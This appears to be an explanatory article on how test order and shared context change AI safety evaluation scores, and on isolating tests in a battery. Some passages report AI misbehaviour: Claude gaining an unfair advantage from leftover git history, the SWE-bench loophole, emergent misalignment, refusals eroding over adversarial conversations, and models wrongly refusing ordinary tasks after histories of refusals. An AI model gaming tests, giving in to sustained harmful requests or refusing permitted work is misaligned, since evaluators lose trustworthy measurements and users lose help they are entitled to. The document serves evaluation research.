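# Ordering and isolating the tests in an AI safety evaluation battery

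## Why the order of tests can change a safety score

A safety evaluation battery is a set of tests that developers or outside evaluators give to one AI model and report together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 contains a large battery that covers single harmful requests, longer harmful conversations, malicious use of the model as a coding agent, instructions that attackers hide in web pages, and honesty about facts. Readers naturally treat each score as a fact about the model, which assumes that the score would have been the same if the tests had run in a different order.

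A *test* is one evaluation in the battery, made of many items and summarised by one score. An *item* is a single question, request or task, such as one request for help with a phishing email in a test of 500 harmful requests. The score here is always a safe rate, the percentage of items on which the model behaves safely. A *run* is one complete pass of a model through the battery, so a tester who gives the model every test on Monday and again on Tuesday has done two runs.

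### How earlier text reaches a later answer

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all of them are autoregressive, which means, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, defines it, that the model gives a probability distribution over the next token given the preceding text. The preceding text includes everything in the input: the developer's instructions, the earlier questions, the model's own earlier answers and whatever its tools returned. So the chance of a safe answer to an item is really

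P(safe | item, *h*),

where *h* stands for the text that came before the item. Write S_B(*h*) for the average of this chance over all the items of a test B. If S_B(*h*) changes with *h*, then "the score on test B" is an incomplete description until somebody specifies *h*.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes an interface that is stateless by default. To continue a conversation, the programmer's software resends the whole conversation with each new request, which is why the model appears to remember it. Programmers can also write the earlier replies by hand instead of using the model's own.

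A *session* is a stretch of interaction in which earlier content is still visible to the model or still affects it. One experiment in *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages sway the judgments of language models, put 21 items to a model in a single conversation, so the model answered the last item with the previous 20 questions and its answers in context. Whole tests can also become context for later ones. If a model refuses 500 harmful requests and a test of flattery follows in the same conversation, those refusals are part of the input to every flattery item, so the two scores are not independent.

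Tests that appear together in a report may have been run in separate sessions. A *fresh context* is a session in which the model has no access to anything from earlier tests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), researchers asked a model to predict whether it would refuse a request, then gave it the same request in a fresh context. If the model had still been able to see its prediction, they could not have known whether it had foreseen its answer or had only stayed consistent with what it had just written.

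### An order effect in people

Survey researchers ran into this problem decades before there were language models to test. Pew Research Center gives the usual explanation, that earlier questions provide context for later ones. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) cites a well-known example from a 2002 review by Moore, a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997. Gallup asked half of 1,002 respondents whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then the US president, was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order.

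| | Said yes when asked first | Said yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's when respondents had just judged the other man. Order effects can be much larger. Stark et al. cite a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

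Both figures for trust in Clinton, 50% and 57%, are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is about people who were asked about Clinton first, and the second is about people who had just been thinking about Gore. Asking which figure is the true level of trust assumes that there is a fixed set of people who think Clinton honest and that a pollster merely finds out who belongs to it, as Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023) explain in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*. If that were so, the order of the questions could not have changed the result.

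Gallup's design is a simple example of *counterbalancing*, which means choosing orders so that each test takes each position, or follows each other test, equally often. Each question came first in half the interviews. Gallup needed two groups of people because each person can hear the Clinton question for the first time only once. In Wang and Busemeyer's account, answering a question changes the respondent's state of belief, and the respondent answers the next question from that changed state. A pollster can't undo this change. Medical researchers who give several drugs to the same patient have a similar problem, and they wait between treatments for the earlier drug to wear off, often without knowing how long that takes.

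A tester can reset a language model immediately by clearing the earlier text, because answering a question does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The tester can ask the same model the Clinton question first a thousand times, then ask it after the Gore question a thousand times, and compare the answers. Individual answers will still vary because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but clearing the text returns those probabilities to what they were at the start.

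This holds only if the model can no longer access the earlier text. OpenAI's documentation describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, but it also describes stored conversations that carry messages and tool outputs across sessions, devices and jobs. If a tester reuses such a conversation, or leaves the model's notes from one test in a folder it can open during the next, the tests are in effect one session, even if each starts in a new window.

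### An invented battery

The following example is made up, and simple enough to work through by hand. A battery has four tests:

- Test A measures refusal of harmful requests.
- Test B measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The safe rate is the share of items on which the model does not do this.
- Test C measures unsafe tool use, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to delete.
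- Test D measures honesty under pressure, when a user or a task rewards a false statement.

Suppose that doing A raises the safe rate of every later test in the session by 8 percentage points, that order has no other effect, and that B's safe rate in a fresh context is 80%. Eight points is below the range that Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) reported in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, which was gains of about 9 to 52 points across seven models after twenty ordinary tasks.

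Now a tester runs the model through A, B, C and D in one session, always in that order. A's score is accurate because no test comes before it. B's score is 88%. If *c* and *d* are the safe rates that C and D would have in a fresh context, the tester records *c* + 8 and *d* + 8. The scores for B, C and D are each 8 points higher than they would be in a fresh context.

The tester cannot tell from the results whether A changed B's score. Let *b* be B's safe rate in a fresh context and *k* the number of points that A adds. The tester knows only that *b* + *k* = 88. That fits *b* = 80 and *k* = 8, as we supposed, but it also fits *b* = 88 and *k* = 0, or *b* = 92 and *k* = −4. C and D do not help, because each adds one measurement and one unknown. Even if the tester knew that A adds the same amount to all three tests, there would be three equations and four unknowns.

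If anything, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. The 95% margin of error on B is about 2.8 points either side of 88% with 500 independent items, and about 0.6 points with 10,000 independent answers. As the interval narrows around 88%, 80% falls further outside it, and the close agreement between runs looks like reliability.

An 8-point error can change decisions. A developer who requires 85% on B before release would pass this model, even though it falls short when a conversation opens with one of B's items. If someone later drops A from the battery, B's score falls to 80% and the model appears to have got worse, although only the schedule has changed. The error can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model that scores 84% on B with or without A before it would be 4 points better than the first model in a fresh context and 4 points worse in the battery.

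With the fixed order, we also can't tell what kind of effect changed the scores. A *carryover effect* is a change in a score caused by which particular tests came before, such as the 8 points from A. A *position effect* is a change caused by how early or late a test comes, whatever preceded it. If every test gained 8 points simply by not being first, the order A, B, C, D would produce the same four scores. Running the tests in the order B, A, C, D would distinguish the two effects. B would score 80% either way, but A would gain 8 points only if the cause is position.

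Designs with several orders extend this swap. A *Latin square* is a table in which each row is the order for one run, each column is a position, and each test appears once in every row and column. For three tests, the rows ABC, BCA and CAB form one. Every test takes every position once, but B immediately follows A in two rows, while A never immediately follows B. A *Williams design* is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which every test immediately follows every other test equally often. Adding the reversed rows CBA, ACB and BAC to the first three produces such a pair. Besides balanced orders, remedies for order effects include a fresh context for each test and a new random order for each run.

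The order of answer options within a single question is a separate problem, and rearranging whole tests does not solve it. It has its own literature, including *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 548 Gallup experiments.

### Three scores for test B

A battery report could give any of three numbers for B, and in the invented example they all differ.

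| Quantity | Definition | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated score | The score a test gets when run in a fresh context | 80% |
| Order-averaged score | The mean score of a test over a stated set of orders | 84%, if A precedes B in half of the orders |
| Score after prior work | The score of a test after a stated amount and kind of earlier activity in the session | 88%, after A |

In the notation from earlier, the isolated score is S_B with an empty *h*, and the score after prior work is S_B with A as the earlier text. The fixed order therefore gave a real measurement of B after A, but the tester mistakenly recorded it as B's score without noting that A came first.

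B's expected safe rate is either 80% or 88%, depending on whether A precedes it, so the order-averaged score of 84% is the only one of the three scores that does not match B's rate in any order. Averaging over all 24 possible orders of the four tests gives (80 + 88) / 2 = 84% because A precedes B in 12 of them. A set of orders in which A precedes B three times out of four gives 86%. An order-averaged score reported without its set of orders is therefore about as incomplete as a score reported without its *h*.

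*Order variance* is the part of a score's variance caused by the order of the tests. If half the orders give 80% and half give 88%, each score is 4 points from the mean, so the order variance is 16 squared percentage points and the standard deviation is 4 points. The tester who only ran A, B, C, D had zero order variance, so the repeated runs agreed closely even though B scored 8 points higher than it did in isolation.

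The right score to report depends on what the reader wants to predict. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier turns in a conversation change a model's answers, treats the measured behavior as a property of the request and its conversation together, and recommends that an evaluation handle context the way the deployed system does. This suggests reporting the isolated score for an assistant whose users mostly open a new chat and ask one question. For an agent that works through a queue of tasks in one session, the score should be measured after work that resembles those tasks. For example, a safe rate of 88% measured after a refusal test is weak evidence of how safely the same model will behave after an afternoon of editing spreadsheets.

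## How much earlier tasks change later answers

The invented battery had a carryover effect of 8 points. On real models, researchers have measured effects from zero to more than 50 points, and some lower the safe rate instead of raising it.

In most of the experiments, researchers give a model the same items twice, once with no earlier text and once after some earlier text, and compare the scores. Because the items are the same, a difference in scores can't come from one set being harder. But the researchers usually write the earlier text themselves, and it is rarely another safety test, so applying their results to a battery takes some judgment.

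### Ordinary tasks before a harmful request

Some of the largest gains come from an experiment on agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Sun and colleagues tested whether an agent's safety depends on how much work it has already done in the session. Their benchmark, Safety Over Depth for Agents (SODA), simulates 16 settings, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital's patient records, with three to eight tools in each. It contains 400 threats, which are requests to use the tools for fraud, privacy violations or other harm.

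Before each threat, the agent completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or listing files. The researchers drew the tasks at random from a pool for the same setting, and none related to safety. The agent actually carried out the tasks, so its tool calls and their results were still in the context when the threat arrived. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged from the full record whether the agent had done harm or meant to.

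| Model | Safe rate after 0 tasks | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 14.3 |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 13.2 |
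| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 8.9 |

All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.6 points, so chance differences between runs are far too small to explain the gains. The models improved at different rates. Llama-3.1-8B gained 33 of its 52 points after a single task, while Qwen3-4B gained less than 2 points from the first task and was still improving between the fifteenth and the twentieth.

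The ranking of the models also changes, as it did in the invented example. With no earlier tasks, Gemma4-4B was safer than Qwen3-30B, at 61.8% against 59.1%. After twenty tasks, Qwen3-30B was ahead, at 79.1% against 75.0%, and Qwen3-4B had also overtaken Qwen3.5-9B.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two published tests. AgentHarm has 176 openly harmful tasks for agents, and Agent Safety Bench has 2,000 tasks, many of them closer to the borderline. Running twenty ordinary tasks first, matched to each test, raised the safe rate by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm but only 8 on Agent Safety Bench. Agent Safety Bench also used a different, stricter judge, which may account for part of the gap. Either way, a tester can't measure the effect on one test and subtract it from the others.

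The same kind of prior work barely changed ability scores. On two tool-use tests, the average changes were 0.1 and 0.6 points. A tester who checked for order effects only on ability tests would have concluded that the prior work was harmless.

The developer's instructions also affect the size of this gain. When Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, the gain for Qwen3.5-9B almost vanished, with scores of 78.6% after no earlier tasks and 78.8% after twenty. The same instruction made the gain larger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 14.8% to 87.4%. An estimate of the order effect under one set of instructions may therefore be quite wrong for another.

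### Which part of the history matters

To find out which part of the history mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced the task requests, the agent's replies or both. Their barest version had twenty exchanges with both sides blank, leaving only the chat format. Restoring the requests raised the safe rate by 17 points on average, and restoring the replies without the requests raised it by 8. The requests therefore seem to have mattered more than the replies.

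Llama-3.3-70B's safe rate rose from 24% to 75% when the history had real requests and blank replies, but only from 24% to 26% when it had real replies and random text in place of the requests. The largest rise, from 25% to 86%, came when every reply was a short agreeable phrase. A record of constant agreement thus made this model less willing to agree to harm, contrary to what one might expect.

Two of the Qwen models don't fit the pattern. Qwen3.5-9B gained 24 points when both sides of the history were random text, more than the 14 it gained from real work. Qwen3-30B lost 10 points when both sides were blank, so not every kind of earlier context makes these models safer.

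Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually activate a more cautious "agent persona". They also examined the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token, at the moment it began to answer a threat. A straight line separated the states that led to safe behaviour from those that led to unsafe behaviour with over 90% accuracy, and more states fell on the safe side as the number of earlier tasks grew. This result is compatible with the persona idea but hardly tests it, because the researchers fitted the line to the outcomes. If a model behaves more safely for any reason, more of its states should fall on the safe side.

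Filling the history with a stock phrase, instead of having the model do the earlier tasks, changed the safe rate and also reduced ability, so a tester who takes this shortcut may not reproduce the order effect accurately. Llama-3.1-8B's score on API-Bank, one of the two tests of tool use, fell from 78% to 50% after twenty stock phrases, apparently because the model had learned from the history to answer in words instead of calling the tools.

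### A history of refusals

One of Sun and colleagues' side experiments resembles running other tests after a refusal test, like test A in the invented battery. They filled the history with harmful requests, each followed by a short written refusal, and then gave the model new items.

On SODA, safe rates reached 90% to 99% after twenty such refusals, well above the levels after ordinary work. On AgentHarm, Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 27% to 92%, but Qwen3-30B's fell from 63% to 22% and Gemma4-4B's from 74% to 64%. Those falls could not have been predicted from the SODA results, where the same history helped.

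They also tried ordinary tasks after the refusals, to see how many of these the models would wrongly refuse:

| Model | Ordinary tasks refused with no history | After 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.8% |

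Part of the two Llama models' extra safety came from being unwilling to do anything. A battery that reports only safe rates would count this as an improvement. Running a usefulness test after a refusal test could also make a model look much less helpful than it is in a fresh context.

In a real battery, the model would produce the refusals itself, and there would be fewer of them. Llama-3.1-8B was safe on only 5.7% of SODA's threats when each came first, so its earlier answers would mostly be compliant. The carryover from a refusal test depends on how the model did on that test, which is one reason to expect it to differ between models.

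### Runs of yes-or-no judgments

Language models also grade work, including other models' answers. In *AMEL*, Temkit asked whether a model that has just given a string of verdicts judges the next item as it would in a fresh conversation. The main experiment used 84,088 calls to 12 models.

A model judged whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate for a forum, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each kind of question had 21 test items. The model answered each item ten times in a fresh conversation, and ten times after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers. In some histories 90% of the answers were "no", in some 90% were "yes", and in the rest they were split evenly.

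Temkit measured the change with a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh conversation)

The target is the most common answer in the history. Suppose a model is asked whether some code is ready, and it answers "no" in four of ten fresh conversations and in seven of ten after a history of mostly "no" answers. Its bias score is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, a shift of 30 percentage points towards the history. A negative score means a shift away from the history. A balanced history has no most common answer, so Temkit used "no" as the target there.

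The mean bias score was −0.054, or about 5 points. In more practical terms, the majority verdict flipped in 15.3% of the comparisons. The rate was 29% for code review, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. A model's fresh answers to the same item agreed with each other about 97% of the time, so chance should account for only a small share of the flips.

The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no". The formula implies the reverse:

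| History | Target answer | Mean bias score | Implied change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | up 11.3 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | up 5.3 points |
| Balanced | "no" | −0.101 | up 10.1 points |

Other results in *AMEL* are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "yes" a probability of 13% on the code items in a fresh conversation, and every history Temkit tried raised that figure. Temkit also lists five forum comments that this model rejected in all ten fresh trials but accepted in all ten trials after a history of mostly "no". Most likely, any history made most of these models more willing to say "yes". If so, the mean of 5 points understates the effect, because a positive score for one kind of history cancels negative scores for the others. Counting all three kinds of history as changes in "yes" gives an average of about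 9 points.

Answers to uncertain items shifted more. Temkit classed an item as certain if a model gave the same answer to it in all its fresh trials. The mean bias score was −0.041 for certain items and −0.135 for the most uncertain ones. As Cohen's *d* (the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts), these are −0.15 and −0.36. If refusals behave like these verdicts, results should shift less on a safety test made of requests that a model always refuses than on one made of borderline requests.

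The overall *d* was −0.17, but this is uncertain because Temkit's software couldn't extract a "yes" or "no" from 7.09% of the responses. Many of these were long conditional answers from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. If all the missing answers had gone one way, *d* would be −0.32, and if all had gone the other way, about −0.03. Neither extreme is likely, but an effect near −0.03 would be too small to matter for most purposes.

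The effect also varied by model. GPT-4.1 Nano had a *d* of −0.34, twice that of the much more capable GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5 4B showed no significant effect, and Qwen3 4B showed a small effect in the opposite direction (+0.19).

The effect did not grow with more history, as the mean bias score was practically the same after 5 earlier questions as after 50. Temkit tested no histories shorter than 5 questions, so the effect may reach its full size after one question or may need all five. One exception was in the probabilities behind Llama 3.2 3B's answers, where going from 5 questions to 50 raised the probability of "yes" by a further 4 points after histories of mostly "no" and 13 points after histories of mostly "yes".

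A follow-up tested whether position matters. Temkit put five questions with mostly "no" answers at the start of a 50-question history, at the end of it, or spread through it, and kept the other 45 balanced. The bias scores on code review were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, with no significant difference. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, but the five questions seem to have had almost no effect on the scores, so moving them would make little difference even if position mattered. A wholly balanced history of 50 questions had already given the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38.

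Another follow-up on the same items replaced the balanced verdicts with 50 answered factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero, and Llama 3.2 3B's shrank from −0.45 to −0.18. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judgments, and a smaller part, at least in Llama, from having any history at all. This follow-up covered only two small models and one kind of question.

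The main experiment used artificial histories, though a smaller experiment on sorted and interleaved batches let models build up their own. The result also applies to scoring, which another model often does in a safety battery. If that judge reads 500 answers in one conversation, its verdicts may drift even when the model under test had a fresh context for every item.

### Questionnaires and ability tests

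Personality questionnaires are convenient for studying order effects because they have many short items and no right answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire, first with a fresh conversation for each item and then with all the items in one session. It also compared three orders within a session: random, grouped by personality trait, and rotating through the five traits.

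GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had much the same personality profile in every order. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed with the order, and grouping by trait changed them most. With the order fixed and sampling at its least random setting, these two models gave identical answers on every run, so sampling noise does not explain the shift.

However, earlier items did affect the two GPT models, which changed more than the other two when Sandhan and colleagues moved them from fresh conversations to a single session. Comparing several orders would not have revealed this, because every order puts the items in the same session. If all orders give the same score, the order doesn't matter, but the score may still be far from the one the model would get with each item in a fresh conversation.

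A shared session can also make results look more reliable than they are. Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the questionnaire three times, with the answer options rearranged each time. The model gave the same score in all three runs on 45% of the items in fresh conversations and on 91% in a single session. In the single session it was copying the pattern of its own earlier answers, so the runs agreed with each other while its personality profile moved away from the one measured in fresh conversations.

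Some models copied the answers in their history far more than others did. Sandhan and colleagues rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have chosen the middle option every time. The models normally chose that option on two or three of the 120 items. With the rewritten history, the GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

An older result, by contrast, suggests that item order has little effect. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item questionnaire in 2,500 settings that differed in instructions, wording, language and answer format. They shuffled the items throughout and showed the model 17 to 27 at a time. Its trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.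 Item order was only one possible source of this small spread, so its own effect on the trait scores was probably small too. But Huang and colleagues did not test order separately, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is now mostly of historical interest.

Earlier tasks can raise or lower scores on tests of ability. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave four models six exchanges of one task and then a question from another. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 23% in Mistral-7B and by 8% in GPT-4, relative to accuracy with no earlier task. After six film reviews to classify as positive or negative, algebra accuracy rose by 12% in Mistral-7B and fell by 9% in GPT-4. When the film reviews came last, no earlier task changed accuracy by more than about 5%. The models are old and the margins of error for algebra are wide, but the results do not support the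 idea that a task has a fixed effect on whatever follows it.

### Harmful text earlier in the session

When a model fails an item in a battery, its unsafe answer stays in the context and may encourage failures on unrelated tests. Earlier work found that a few examples of bad advice in one field can lead a model to give bad answers on very different subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

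In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmful text itself or the way it is presented is responsible. They showed a model eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as a series of prompts and responses ending with a blank response for the model to fill, or as documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 broad questions, many about unrelated things such as wishes or philosophy.

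With the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. With the series of responses, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for the advice about money and 31.6 points higher for the advice about sports. The gap appeared in all ten sampled sets of examples. An explicit request to continue in the same style also raised the rate, from 0% to 68% for the money documents. The same request after harmless advice produced no misaligned answers, so the increase depended on both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

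The third case, an ordinary conversation, is the most like a battery. Liu and colleagues put the bad advice into actual earlier turns, as answers the model seemed to have given or as output from a tool, and then asked a new question without asking the model to continue as before. The rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0% and 4.8%. This suggests that a few failures in one test should have little effect on the next, unless the later test tells the model to keep to its earlier approach.

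The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for the advice about money. When Liu and colleagues asked it to continue, it often followed bad advice from answers that appeared to be its own but almost never from tool output, whereas Gemini followed bad advice from both. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap.

Later answers are much less safe when the user is working against the model. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim. In three open-weight models, 85% to 100% of first responses were safe. That fell to 38% to 61% by message 11 and 15% to 44% by message 101.

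This result differs greatly from the gains on SODA, but the histories have little in common. In SODA, the earlier tasks were harmless and the threat was new, while here every message served the same harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis used only two starting requests and one automatic judge. However, many safety batteries contain long adversarial conversations, and it would be unwise to leave one in context for the next test.

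### Very long contexts

If a battery runs in one session, its later tests may come after hundreds of thousands of tokens. That much context can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on the harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused most of them at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the paper reports a final rate of about 10% in its abstract and half the starting rate in its results.

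The models also got worse at harmless tasks, with GPT-4.1-nano's score falling from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's falling to zero. A model in that state may fail to do harm because it can no longer follow instructions, and its refusals may not reflect its safety training. The random tokens also came after the task description, separating it from the model's response. Earlier tests in a battery would come before the task description, and both models lost ability more slowly when the padding was there.

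Real conversation had a weaker effect. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) placed XSTest, a published safety test, after dialogues of up to about a hundred rounds. XSTest mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script, so it measures excessive caution as well as safety. The researchers told seven models to play fictional characters and compared them with the same models given no character. They produced each dialogue once, then asked every XSTest item separately at ten points in it, so that no item could affect another.

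At the start, the models playing a character complied with more unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogues grew longer, they refused more of these questions and came closer to the ordinary models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues connect this with other signs that the models were slipping out of character. With the same test and number of rounds, wrong refusals of safe questions increased only when the dialogue was about the character itself, and not when it consisted of everyday requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

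### What predicts a large effect

In the SODA results, a low isolated score is the best predictor of a large gain from earlier tasks, because it leaves more room to rise. The gains are more alike when measured as a share of unsafe answers. After twenty tasks, five of the seven models gave 49% to 55% fewer unsafe answers, and the other two gave 30% and 35% fewer. Gemma4-26B gained 9 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 38, but both gains removed roughly half of the model's unsafe answers. If that pattern held for a model that is 98% safe in a fresh context, twenty ordinary tasks would add only about 1 point. But nobody has shown that it holds for such a model, and a score near 100% can fall much further than it can rise.

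Earlier tasks change answers to borderline items more than answers to clear ones, as the verdicts in *AMEL* showed. The kind of earlier content matters more than the amount, at least until the context becomes extremely long. Earlier judgments shifted later judgments much more than trivia did, and bad advice spread mainly when the context prompted the model to continue it. Simple measures of how much two tasks differ do little to predict the effect. Gupta and colleagues found that the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy, and that the length of the earlier answers did not correlate with it.

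The answers of newer and stronger models often changed less. GPT-5.2's answers shifted half as much as GPT-4.1 Nano's, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not follow the bad advice that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed. These results are encouraging but limited, because each comparison covers only one kind of history. All the models in SODA are open-weight and have at most 70 billion parameters, and none of these experiments includes a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.

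Few studies run all of one published safety test and then all of another in the same session. Sun and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks for agent safety give each task its own session. Their AgentHarm experiment and the XSTest dialogues come closest, but in both the earlier material was ordinary work or conversation. In the invented battery, the effect of a complete refusal test on a complete sycophancy test was 8 points, but a tester would still have to measure this effect for the particular tests and model.

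## Running each test in a fresh context

The simplest way to stop test A from affecting test B is to run B in a fresh context. If the separation is complete, the order of the tests doesn't matter. In the invented battery, B scores 80% whether the tester runs it before A, after A or at the same time on another machine. Complete separation takes care, because the conversation is only one of several ways one test can affect another.

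### Choosing the level of isolation

A tester has to decide how often to reset. The choice determines what can still affect an answer:

| Reset before each | What can still affect an answer | Test B, run after A |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The developer's instructions and the item itself | 80% |
| Test | Earlier items of the same test | 80%, if B's items don't affect each other |
| Session of several tests | Earlier items and earlier tests | 88% |

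Resetting only between sessions keeps Monday's run from affecting Tuesday's, but test A still raises test B's score by 8 points on both days. Resetting before each test removes A's effect, but B's own items can still affect each other. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, copied the pattern of its earlier answers through a 120-item questionnaire. Resetting before each test and resetting before each item both fit the definition of an isolated score, so a battery report should specify which one the tester used.

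For tests made of separate requests, resetting the context before each item is the sensible default. If an item is itself a long conversation, such as a fifty-message attempt to wear down a refusal, the context is reset only before the first message. If a test measures how earlier context affects later behavior, for example whether an agent still follows an instruction it received ten tasks ago, it makes more sense to reset once, before the whole test.

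### What to reset

Clearing the conversation is usually easy. With a stateless interface, the tester's software sends only the developer's instructions and the new test item. Other ways that earlier tests can affect later ones need separate attention.

Many assistants and agents keep notes about a user or project between conversations. The tester should switch this memory off or empty it before each reset.

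If an agent can open files, those left by earlier attempts can affect its results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises starting every attempt from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a record of earlier versions of files) left by previous attempts. Earlier attempts can also lower scores by using up a machine's memory, so that several later attempts may fail together for a reason unrelated to the model.

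Accounts can also carry information between tests. If test C lets an agent delete messages from a simulated inbox, those messages will still be missing in test D unless the tester restores them. Names are easy to overlook, but Microsoft (2026) warns developers that user names, directory names and workspace paths can skew an agent's behaviour. A name that stays the same affects every test alike, but a folder called "test_3_after_refusals" changes with the order and so reintroduces the order effects that the reset was meant to remove.

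If another model scores the answers, it also needs a fresh context for each one, because earlier verdicts can sway later ones, as Temkit found. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of a grade, so that the verdict on whether an agent was helpful, for example, can't influence the verdict on whether it did harm. If the budget doesn't allow a fresh judge for every answer, Temkit would reserve them for items where the judge's token probabilities show uncertainty.

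### Checking for leaks

One way to check that a reset worked is to plant a marker in one session and look for it in the next. LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* does this in two parts for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The first part shares a secret with the agent and checks whether the agent knows it in a later session. The second writes a file in one session and checks whether the agent can reach it from the next. Each part scores 0 for a leak and 1 for no leak.

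A tester can trace leaks between tests by planting a different random string in each place that might carry information over, such as the conversation, the memory, a file and a simulated account. If a string turns up in a later test, the tester can tell which route it took. It is better to search the logged inputs and files for the strings than to rely on the model's answer, because a model might decline to repeat something it understood to be secret. Earlier history can also influence a model that never mentions it.

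The other check is to repeat the first test at the end. Suppose a tester runs the invented battery in the order B, A, C, D, B, with a reset before each test. The model should score about 80% on B both times. If it scores 80% and then 88%, something changed between the two runs. With 500 independent items in each run, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so this check would usually catch an 8-point leak but often miss a 3-point one. Asking for four answers to every item narrows the margin somewhat.

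The two scores could also differ because the provider has changed the model. To find out, the tester can run B once more from a new account on a clean machine. A score of 80% suggests a leak, since the new account has no history. A score of 88% suggests a change in the model or the service.

Keeping full transcripts helps when someone discovers a leak later. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. After people found a loophole involving git history, they could use the published logs to work out how much it had affected the leaderboard.

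### What evaluation frameworks do by default

Most testers don't write the code for this themselves. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), isolates each test item, which it calls a sample. Each sample gets its own instance of the sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can run commands, even when the tester defines the sandbox once for the whole test, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. Each sample also has its own store for recording state, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*.

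These defaults are good, but they have limits:

- The "local" setting uses the computer's ordinary file system and provides no sandbox at all.
- Web search and the tester's own tools run outside the sandbox, so Inspect can't reset whatever they change.
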